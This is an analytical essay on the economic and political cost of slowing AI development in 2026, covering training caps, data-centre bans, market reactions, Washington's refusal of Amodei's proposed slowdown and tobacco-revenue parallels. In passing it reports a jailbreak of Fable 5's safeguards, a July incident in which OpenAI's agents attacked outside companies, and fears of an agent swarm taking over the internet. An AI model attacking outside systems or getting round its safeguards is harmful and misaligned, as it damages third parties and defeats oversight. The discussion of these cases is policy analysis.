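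AI's share of economic growth can be very different from its share of GDP. Suppose AI spending rises from 2% to 3% of GDP in a year when the economy grows by 2%. Ignoring imports, AI has contributed about one percentage point, or half of all growth. If spending then stays at that level for a year, its contribution falls to zero and growth slows, but the country produces no less than before. If spending ends completely, the country could lose output worth 3% of GDP, about three times what AI added to growth the year before. A high share of growth can therefore overstate the harm if AI spending stops rising and understate the harm if it collapses.

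A rough calculation for the United States starts from Apollo's 2%. Bivens guesses that a third or more of the equipment is imported. If a third of all the spending goes on imports, a complete stop would cost American producers about 1.3% of GDP. A $10 trillion fall in share prices would take off another 0.5% to 0.65%, bringing the total to a little under 2%, or most of a year's growth at the IMF's forecast rate. Bivens's own estimate is lower because he counts only the recent boost from AI, not all the spending. He puts that boost at close to one percentage point of growth over a year, and EPI's later summary, *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, puts it at more than one. Bivens thinks losing it quickly could come close to causing a recession.

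Van Nieuwerburgh goes further, saying that without data centres the United States would "basically be in a recession right now". This seems too strong for 2026 because it counts nearly all the spending as a net addition to American output, and Chinn's third-quarter figures suggest otherwise.

The loss could exceed 2% if laid-off workers cut their spending or if lenders panicked. It would be smaller if the Federal Reserve cut interest rates and other companies took up the idle workers and capital, and it should shrink over time as they did so. The IMF's bad case for the world is of a similar order of magnitude. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *IMF总裁警告：AI这条腿一旦打晃，全球金融都要遭殃* (2026) reports an IMF scenario from October in which AI disappoints investors, American shares fall by 20%, and world output in 2028 is 1.1% lower than it would otherwise have been.

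## What different kinds of brake would cost

A complete stop to AI spending might cost the United States a little under 2% of GDP, but few of the people who want to slow AI are asking for one. Most of their proposals would leave existing data centres running, and several would let companies keep building. The cost of a brake depends on which payments would end as soon as it took effect and which later investments would no longer look profitable.

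### A cap on frontier training

AI developers use much the same chips to develop new models and to run finished ones for customers, so if a government forbids them to train anything more capable, they can still use the chips to run existing models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a temporary pause during which companies could be required to use all their computing power this way. They think the US government could order this today with little preparation.

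*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for a milder version. Its example company starts out using 64% of its computing power for research into more capable models and 19% for serving customers. Under a cap on that research, its share falls to 19% and the share for customers rises to 51%, with most of the rest going to safeguards and safety research. The company keeps the same number of chips and pays the same rent and much the same electricity bill. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, though they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

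Jobs could survive in the same way. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that chooses to pause and moves its researchers to products and alignment (making AI do what people intend) instead of firing them.

The company's income is less secure. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers could use about 2.7 times as much computing power as before, but they would probably buy all of it only if prices fell. That would benefit users, but not investors who had counted on the old prices.

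New investment is even more exposed, because companies are ordering chips for models that do not exist yet. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and lasts five years. After running costs, the owner expects it to earn $3 billion a year if models keep improving, but only $2 billion with today's models. At an interest rate of 10%, five years of the higher income are worth $11.4 billion today and five years of the lower income $7.6 billion, which is less than the data centre costs. A company that expects a lasting cap on training therefore won't build it, but one that has already built it will keep it running because it still earns $2 billion a year.

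A training cap would cost little at first and more as companies revised their plans. If the hyperscalers cut their capital spending by a quarter (a guess), the cut would equal about 0.5% of GDP. A third of that money goes abroad, so American producers would lose roughly 0.3% of GDP, not counting any fall in share prices.

The cap would cost much more if governments did not trust each other to obey it. Barnett notes that if states could not verify how their rivals were using their chips, they might, as a last resort, switch off their own chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it. A country that did this would also lose the income from its existing models.

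### Release delays, limits on uses and construction bans

Delaying a model's release after the developer has paid to train it costs the developer the income the model would have earned during the delay. If rivals usually overtake a model after twelve months, a two-month review takes away a sixth of its time in the lead. But if rivals have to wait for their own reviews, they overtake it two months later, and the developer gets most of the income late instead of losing it. Chip orders should hardly change as long as companies can predict how long a review will take, but a review that might last two months or two years is closer to a ban.

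Lifland and colleagues also propose a delay that need not affect sales. Companies would have to wait some months, perhaps nine, after training a model before using it to automate AI research. They could presumably sell it to customers in the meantime.

Under a limit on uses, developers lose only the customers it covers. A rule against automated hiring decisions would cost the sellers of hiring software some income, but the chips could be used for other customers. A ban on using AI for programming would cost far more, and the businesses that wanted to use it would bear much of the loss. If most of the economic gain from AI comes from using it, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues, a broad limit on uses could eventually cost a country more than a cap on training, even if all construction continued.

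A ban on new data centres cuts capital spending directly. Builders lose work first, and then makers of chips and generators lose orders. If the ban covers only new permits, spending falls gradually as companies finish the projects they have started. A single county's refusal may cost the country nothing, because the developer can build in another county, but a national moratorium would send projects abroad or end them. Owners of existing data centres might benefit, since they could charge more for scarce capacity.

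Meanwhile, developers could keep training new models in the buildings they already had. A construction ban is therefore probably the most expensive of these brakes per month of delay to more capable models. Its cost per month of delay depends on how much AI progress requires additional computing power.

### Progress without more computing power

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

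When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, it treated 10^26 FLOPs of training compute as a starting point for regulation. A ban on training runs above that threshold would have left most of the year's Claude models legal, so it would have cost little but also been weak. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said this threshold alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended that oversight begin at 10^25 FLOPs.

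In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov fairly replied that "most" models doesn't rule out the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more. A cap at 10^26 might therefore still have stopped the models that mattered most.

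Any fixed cap also weakens with time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a government would have to cut its cap to a sixth of the previous level every year to keep the best permitted model from improving. Barnett cites estimates from three to sixty times a year and concludes that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research as well. Restrictions on research would slow progress without directly cancelling chip orders.

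AI progress and spending therefore don't have to slow together. A country could halt construction and still see models improve quickly. It could also slow that improvement by redirecting computing power from research to customers, as Larsen and Dean propose, while much of the spending continued.

But the separation is only partial. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the computing power used in a model's final training run doesn't include what went into earlier experiments. Some methods also work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Companies that could not scale up would gain less from such methods. Davidson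 thinks this matters little to whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips.

Another way to separate the two is to limit results instead of computing power. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. A company would stop at each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue, but it could still buy as many chips as it liked. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company might therefore improve its models considerably without reaching the next limit.

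### The June 2026 block on two models

The US government has already applied a brake during the AI boom. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. The order was an export control directive that cited national security powers. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

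Anthropic had launched these models, its most powerful, only three days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It called the order disproportionate. By 24 June the government also faced a lawsuit over the restrictions, Hale (2026) reported in *'Way out of line'*.

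The government backed down in stages, and the block lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 27 June 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

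The order had no visible effect on the economy, which grew faster in the next quarter. A visible effect would not be expected, since a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $2.5 billion if it earned nothing for 18 days, or less than 0.01% of American GDP. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and customers could also switch to its competitors. The order did not stop anyone from building data centres or training models, although shutting out foreign employees may have hampered Anthropic's research.

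The block counts against the view that a government won't restrain AI while the economy depends on it. Officials took a leading company's best products off the market within days, on evidence that the company considered trivial. The block is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that governments avoid expensive brakes, because it cost the country almost nothing. An order covering every company's best models for a year would have been a much better test.

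### The market on 14 September

American share prices fell only slightly on Monday 14 September 2026, after Amodei had called over the weekend for a broader slowdown and Sam Altman of OpenAI and other heads of AI companies had backed him. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 0.48%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology shares, fell by 0.56% (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026)). A crash would not have been surprising, since optimism about AI had been the main reason for the past year's rise in share prices, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). If the whole market fell as much as the S&P 500, Bivens's rule of 2 cents per dollar implies that consumption would fall by about 0.02% of GDP.

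Share prices diverged sharply, although the overall change was small. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that morning that the chipmaker Nvidia was down more than 3% and its rivals Intel and AMD were down 5% to 6%. Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, while Amazon was down 1.6%. By the close, technology shares had lost 1.67%, and communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, had gained 2.79%.

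Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the sellers of AI equipment far more than the hyperscalers that buy it. If models improved more slowly, the hyperscalers could stop adding data centres and collect income from the ones they had. Their revenue might keep growing while their capital spending fell. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged.

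If investors were reasoning like Luria, they expected a slowdown to cut AI investment but not to ruin the companies that pay for the boom. That would support the premise that a brake would cut spending. But Dan Ives, another analyst, thought Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, in which case Meta's shares could rise even if nobody expected it to spend less.

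A share price also reflects how likely investors think an event is. If a slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by a third and investors see a 10% chance of one, its shares should fall by about 3.3%. The same fall could also mean that investors are certain of a slowdown but expect it to do little harm. Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was under way, since no company had announced that it would stop training. The weekend's news was mainly about company heads asking for restraint, so the prices are weak evidence of what a law would do.

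The same day, oil rose above $105 a barrel, the interest rate on 30-year government bonds reached 5.38%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that Wednesday. All of this would normally push shares down, so the AI news may explain even less of the fall than it seems to. But oil and interest rates are a poor explanation for the gap between Nvidia and Alphabet, so that gap is better evidence of the AI news's effect than the fall in the index.

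Nvidia's shares hit a record on 6 October, so any alarm about a slowdown did not hold them down for long. By 10 November they had fallen by nearly 30%, wiping out $1.7 trillion (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Shares Just Crashed Nearly 30% in Five Weeks*). *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) attributes that week's losses to a board investigation of chief executive Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and high inflation. Huang lost his job on 12 November. The sell-off then spread through AI shares and renewed doubts that the industry could keep spending so heavily (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending*).

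On 23 November Nvidia regained almost $1 trillion in market value after Trump ordered the company to reinstate Huang. Two days later its shares fell by more than 8% and the S&P 500 by more than 2%, over four times the index's loss on 14 September. Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Has Now Fallen Far Below When Jensen Huang Was First Fired*, lists possible limits on data centres after the midterm elections among several worries. Share prices from these weeks can't show how investors eventually judged the call for a slowdown, because the Huang affair affected them far more than anything else did.

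They do show that AI shares can fall a long way without an immediate slump. *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (Bomey, 2026) reported signs of a strong economy on the day of that second fall. By Bivens's rule, a loss of $1.7 trillion would eventually cut consumption by $34 billion, only about 0.1% of GDP.

### Whether the investment would come back

Some opponents of a pause think it would end the AI boom for good. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause probably means an AI winter, a long period of little funding or progress. On this view, AI advances through better chips, which come slowly, and through growing investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. Investors' enthusiasm would be hard to revive once lost, and wolajacy cites the Huang crisis as an example of how easily they lose it.

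They also came back with nearly a trillion dollars in one day, though only briefly. The argument leaves out better algorithms, which Kaplan considers the main source of recent gains. After a pause, companies would still have their data centres and models, plus any improvements in method the rules had allowed. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to believe that people would give up such a valuable technology for very long. Still, a chip supplier that closed production lines during the pause could not reopen them quickly, so a delay of some years seems possible.

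Two days before Amodei's call, Matthew Yglesias (2026) addressed a different fear in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. A reader had asked whether a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and bring down the economy. Yglesias objected to "partial equilibrium thinking", in which people subtract data centre construction from growth and assume nothing else changes. He points out that the resources now going to AI "would not otherwise sit idle".

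Luria's forecast suggests one way this could work. Hyperscalers that stopped building would have a lot of spare cash, which they could use to repay debt or pay out to shareholders, who could invest it elsewhere. But a specialised chip factory cannot switch to making furniture, and a sudden collapse could bankrupt lenders before laid-off workers found new jobs, so Yglesias's reply works best for a brake that companies can anticipate.

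He and wolajacy could both be right. AI investment might stay low for years while the rest of the economy recovered, in which case a pause would be a disaster for Nvidia but a moderate, temporary cost for the country. Officials would then have less reason than the companies to fear a brake, but they may not see it that way. Yglesias suspects that the Trump administration became the industry's greatest friend because it believed the same faulty subtraction, and an exaggerated estimate of the cost can deter a government as effectively as an accurate one.

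## Do governments give way to economic cost?

If Yglesias is right that the Trump administration became friendly to the AI industry because it overestimated the cost of a slowdown, the industry benefited from that fear without having to create it. Political scientists explained this kind of influence in the 1970s and 1980s, when the disputes were about pollution, wages and taxes.

### Restraint without lobbying

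Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, gave the best-known account of why governments give way to economic cost in *The Market as Prison* (1982). A government in a market economy can forbid a company to do many things, but it can't order one to invest, and owners invest only when they expect a profit. If a government makes factories pay to clean up the rivers they pollute, some planned factories will look unprofitable and nobody will build them. Builders and suppliers then lose work, unemployment rises, and voters blame the party in power at the next election. Ministers who foresee this may drop the plan before any company has heard of it.

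Owners punish the government without intending to when they turn down bad investments. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because this punishment is automatic. Automatic punishment also makes structural power hard to measure, because nobody can count the proposals that officials never made.

In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977), the sociologist Fred Block asked why officials who don't own businesses would look after the interests of people who do. He argued that business owners are mostly busy with their own firms and often don't know what would keep the whole economic system healthy. Officials look after the system instead, because they would lose votes and tax revenue in a slump. They therefore watch business confidence, the general willingness of investors to invest.

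Block thought governments pass reforms that businesses hate mainly during depressions, major wars and the rebuilding that follows wars. In a depression, investors have already stopped investing, so they have little left to withhold. During a war, government orders keep factories busy whatever investors think. If he was right, a government would find AI hardest to restrain at the height of the boom and much easier after a crash.

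An official considering a cap on frontier AI training might shelve it because she expects hyperscalers to cancel chip orders, construction firms to lay people off, share prices to fall and voters to turn on her party. Job losses are less of a deterrent here than in Lindblom's example, since AI spending supports few jobs for its size, but the fall in share prices partly offsets that difference.

The effect on votes is less obvious. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An official who cared only about votes might therefore favour a slowdown. The theory still holds if people who favour a slowdown would nonetheless vote against officials over the recession it caused, which seems likely.

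### When the threat fails

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the theory with a mathematical model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). In the model, owners divide their profits between investment and consumption, and a government wants to shift income from owners to workers. An ordinary tax on profits makes investing less rewarding, so owners invest less. But the government can instead tax only the profits that owners consume.

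Call the tax rate *t* and the return on investment *r*. An owner who invests $100 gives up only (1 − *t*) × $100 of consumption today, because the tax would have taken the rest. A year later she has (1 + *r*) × $100. If she takes it out then, she keeps (1 − *t*)(1 + *r*) × $100. For each dollar of consumption she gave up, she gets back

(1 − *t*)(1 + *r*) / (1 − *t*) = 1 + *r*

A tax on consumption cancels out of an owner's decision to invest. With a return of 10%, each dollar of consumption she gives up now gets her $1.10 of consumption later, whether the tax rate is 20% or 60%. A government can therefore take a large part of what owners consume without losing investment.

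This works only if she expects the tax rate to stay the same. If it is 20% now and she expects 60% next year, she gets back 55 cents for each dollar of consumption she gives up, so she does better to spend the money now. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore found that when owners expect a tax, investment can fall before it takes effect.

Their main result is only partly reassuring about measures to slow AI, because a well-designed tax does not change the return on investment, whereas a lasting cap on frontier training lowers the return on new data centres. The closest equivalents to their tax are measures that hardly change what a new data centre will earn, such as placing outside inspectors in AI companies or requiring a test of predictable length before release.

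The warning about expectations applies more directly. A government that debates a slowdown for a year and then drops it could lose investment without gaining any safety. Chipmakers' shares fell on 14 September after several company heads called for a slowdown, which may have been a small example of this effect.

Other critics think the theory takes officials' fears for granted. Stephen Bell argued in *The Power of Ideas* (2012) that businesses have structural power only to the extent that officials believe in the threat. Officials will regulate an industry they think is bluffing, and will hold back if they believe an exaggerated threat. An official who accepts Sacks's claim that AI accounted for 75% of growth has more reason to fear slowing AI down than one who accepts Knightley's estimate of about a third.

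Whether a government gives way also depends on whether a business can leave. In *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued that American employers had great power over welfare policy while the states made it, because a firm could move to a cheaper state. Employers lost much of that power in the 1930s, when the federal government took over. By the same logic, a county that refuses a data centre can easily lose it to the next county, but a company that wanted to escape a federal limit on AI training would have to leave the country. It would then be further from its engineers and customers, and Washington could use export controls to keep American chips from reaching it.

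Trump himself suggested on 29 September 2026 that continued local opposition would force data centres to go overseas (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company can also do economic damage by staying and building less, which neither a border nor an export control prevents.

### Amodei's request

The dispute of autumn 2026 shows how far an American government would go when leading companies asked it for restraint. Amodei published his request on 12 September and gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, he said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, he was alarmed by the incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar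 but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He wanted companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown could preserve both the companies' commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

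His plan had three steps. First, every leading AI company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, as some banks do with their supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require the other companies to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

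Companies could not safely take the second step without the government, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked Washington for an antitrust waiver. Granting this part of his request would have cost the government almost nothing, although any resulting slowdown could still have had an economic cost.

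### Washington's answer, September to December

Trump replied the next day that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that he would like technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer, and warned Congress against rushing into regulation.

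On 24 September, before a meeting with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi but wants to 'leave it*, 2026). He made one cautious move towards China late the following night, when the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries and a communications channel for serious incidents. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI. The dialogue was to meet again by November, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

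The US and Chinese governments both confirmed the AI safety channel on 26 September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The same day, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be putting on the brakes and that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). The channel might help contain an accident, but it doesn't slow either country's research.

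On 29 September Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. They also promised to work to keep their AI from breaking into other systems, The Straits Times reported.

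Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It left open the possibility of turning the promises into law later. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. None of the promises limited how fast a company could improve its models.

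The accord continued the voluntary approach Trump had taken in June, when he signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Senators from both parties had been discussing regulation, but their efforts had stalled, and Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans involved, hoped to resume them after the November elections, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

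By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei credited the accord with recommending similar steps to the rest of the industry. He also praised the White House for the hotline. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still offered only an early outline of possible legislation, which would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

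By the start of December, Amodei had obtained a voluntary version of his first step and the beginnings of the third, but the limits on pace were still only a proposal. The US government had accepted measures that would barely affect investment and refused the limits on pace, which might have disrupted it. This is roughly what a theory of structural power would predict. But the measures it accepted were also the least likely to narrow the American lead over China, so rivalry with China would explain the pattern equally well.

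### The reasons officials gave

Trump did appeal to growth, telling Americans on 14 September not to kill the golden goose (Roytburg 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*). The owner in that fable destroys a steady income, so the remark comes close to the dependence argument. His other economic claims were mostly about future wealth. At the United Nations on 22 September he refused to slow something he said could become bigger than the industrial revolution (digi.no, *Trump sier «superintelligens» blir sentralt under møte med Xi*), and on the day of the accord he promised "unbelievable growth".

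Competition with China came up more often. Trump said in Ireland that whoever wins AI wins, and on 29 September he said the race had no second place. Johnson argued twice in September that a moratorium or heavy regulation would lose the race to China. This reason was also partly commercial: KSL reported that Trump objected to working with Xi on AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors.

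The president also denied that AI posed much danger. "It's a hoax," he told Nvidia's Jensen Huang in a call that Huang took on stage on 14 September (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Twelve days later he compared the fears to climate change and the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, both of which he has also called hoaxes.

Officials also said the country already had enough protection. Trump cited the Justice Department and the advantage of having a "strong and smart" president. Sacks told the companies that they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, so they would have a selfish reason to be careful without any new law.

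These reasons don't fit together very well. A president who is sure that the danger is a hoax has no need to weigh growth against it. The economic stakes may have made disbelief more attractive to Trump, in which case dependence would have influenced him through his view of the danger. That is plausible, but it would be very hard to prove, and the same explanation could be given for almost any refusal.

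Trump also asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Several of the companies' own chief executives had volunteered to bear the cost he was defending them from. This is an extreme case of Bell's point about belief, because an official feared for the industry's survival after much of the industry had asked for restraint. Alternatively, he may have cared about something other than the companies' fortunes.

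### Telling dependence from rivalry

The best test would be to offer the same officials two policies for slowing AI, one that costs the economy a lot but barely slows research, and one that slows research a lot at little economic cost. A ban on new data centres is closer to the first. A rule that moved computing power from research to customers would slow the development of new models more for each dollar lost. The ban should meet more resistance from officials who worry mainly about economic dependence, and the research rule from those who worry mainly about China.

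Trump opposed slowing AI and also promoted data centres, so his conduct in September doesn't settle whether governments give way to economic cost. His support for data centres shows that he would take some political risk for the investment. Five weeks before the midterm elections, a reporter asked whether that support could hurt Republicans, and he answered that the companies would make communities happy with large contributions. But data centres also run the models that are supposed to beat China, so the investment may not have been his only reason for taking the risk.

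An agreement with China would separate the motives only if the American government feared losing the race. A government with that fear should welcome a deal that verifiably slowed both countries, but one that expects to win has much less reason to want it. Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to do anything with China because the United States was leading. If the government refuses a deal because it hopes to win, a better inspection system would not change that, though losing the lead might.

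Chip exports are more revealing, because commercial interests there conflict with the rivalry with China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. The decision suggests that the government sometimes valued sales more than the size of the US lead, although supporters argued that the sales would also help the US compete by keeping China dependent on American technology.

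The June block on Anthropic's models is evidence that governments don't always give way to economic cost. Officials put national security ahead of a leading company's business, even though they had to use export controls because, as Garekar notes, there was no federal law specific to AI safety. But the block cost the economy too little to test whether fear of economic loss would stop a government from acting.

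If governments refuse to slow AI down because their economies depend on it, their resistance should weaken in a long slump. This might not happen at once, because frightened officials might protect the industry more than ever in the first weeks of a crash. Governments' internal estimates of what a slowdown would cost would also be useful evidence, especially if officials changed a decision after reading them.

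The public evidence suggests that Trump refused to slow AI more because of rivalry with China and disbelief in the danger than because of economic dependence on AI. He constantly brought up China, and if he meant it when he called the danger a hoax, he would have refused without any economic reason. Economic growth probably strengthened a decision he had other reasons to make. It might matter more to a president who accepted the danger and no longer feared China, but no such president has yet faced the choice.

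### The European delay

The European Union has much less AI investment to lose than the United States, and it has regulated AI more strictly. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. The United States has no federal law of this kind. This difference is consistent with the idea that economic dependence makes governments less likely to regulate AI. But California is home to much of the industry and still passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks.

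The EU has retreated a little. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing other parts of the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package it presented as a way to make Europe more competitive. The delay moved the main rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies that build AI into products that have their own safety rules got until August 2028.

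European politicians were afraid of missing an AI boom, since they had hardly any boom of their own to protect. This is still a kind of structural power, because Lindblom's factory owners also influence a government through factories they have not yet built. But a government can have this fear while AI spending is low, and the fear may even grow as it falls further behind. Economic fears can therefore restrain regulation even without the entrenchment feedback.

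The choice of what to delay is better evidence that governments respond to economic costs at home. The postponed rules fall heavily on European businesses that use AI, such as employers and banks, whereas most of the leading developers are American. A government trying to protect its own economy would choose roughly this way. But there are also more ordinary explanations. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late, and the duties for developers had already taken effect when the Commission proposed the delay.

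Europe and the United States also differ in their laws, courts and attitudes to regulation, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of AI investment. Tracking what Europe does in future would be a better test. If it builds a large AI industry and then weakens its rules for developers, while foreign competition and official views of the danger stay much the same, economic dependence on AI would be the most likely explanation.

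## Tax revenue: what tobacco shows, and what governments earn from AI

A government can also depend on an industry more directly, for tax revenue. The officials Lindblom described feared losing jobs and votes, but a finance minister may simply fear a budget shortfall. Tobacco is a good case for studying this fear, because governments have relied on cigarette taxes for generations while knowing that cigarettes kill.

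### The settlement of 1998

In the mid-1990s American states began suing cigarette companies to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. On 23 November 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states settled with the four largest manufacturers in the Master Settlement Agreement. The other four states had already made their own deals. The International Center for Law & Economics, in its *Amicus Brief in Fifth Circuit Tobacco Master Settlement Case*, puts the total of the annual payments at $206 billion and the price increase at about 35 cents a pack.

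The payments depend on how many cigarettes Americans buy. Each year the agreement raises the basic sum by inflation or 3%, whichever is higher, then cuts it by 0.98% for every 1% that sales are below their 1997 level. Because of the yearly increase, sales can fall by about 3% a year without shrinking the payments much.

Each company's payment depends on its current market share. The states could lose money if the big companies lost customers to small manufacturers outside the agreement, so they passed laws that made those manufacturers set money aside too. The states now had a reason to protect the big cigarette companies, which they had just sued, from cheaper competitors.

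Many states didn't want to wait for the money, so they sold bonds and pledged future settlement payments to repay them. In 2002 Washington State's Tobacco Settlement Authority pledged 29.2% of the state's later payments. Illinois's Railsplitter Tobacco Settlement Authority (2017) offered $671 million of tobacco bonds.

Borrowing against tobacco payments can make a state more dependent on them, because it has already spent the money and still needs investors to buy its next bonds. But borrowing also shifts some of the risk to investors. Unless the state has guaranteed the bonds, they lose money if people stop smoking, and a state that has sold all its payments has less reason to care whether people do. Washington kept about 70% of its payments, so it still had a lot of revenue to lose.

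### The appeal bond of 2003

In March 2003 a judge in Madison County, Illinois, ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about the safety of "light" cigarettes. State law required the company to post a bond before appealing, and the judge set it at $12 billion (KFF Health News, *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments*). Philip Morris told the states' attorneys general that it was not "financially able" to post that much and might miss its next settlement payment (Myers 2003, *Philip Morris Threatens to Cut Off State Settlement Payments*).

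That payment, about $2.5 billion, was due on 15 April. Within days, 37 attorneys general asked the judge to lower the bond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. The Washington State Attorney General said they wanted a bond low enough not to endanger the payments but high enough to protect Illinois smokers. FMSbonds' *Strange Bedfellows, Good Allies*, a bond dealer's commentary, put the states' projected deficits at more than $100 billion and warned that California, New York and Illinois might have to shelve new tobacco bonds.

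The judge reduced the bond, and in 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the whole judgment. The attorneys general had argued that a missed payment would harm efforts to prevent youth smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…*, replied that only four states were funding prevention at the minimum federal health officials recommended.

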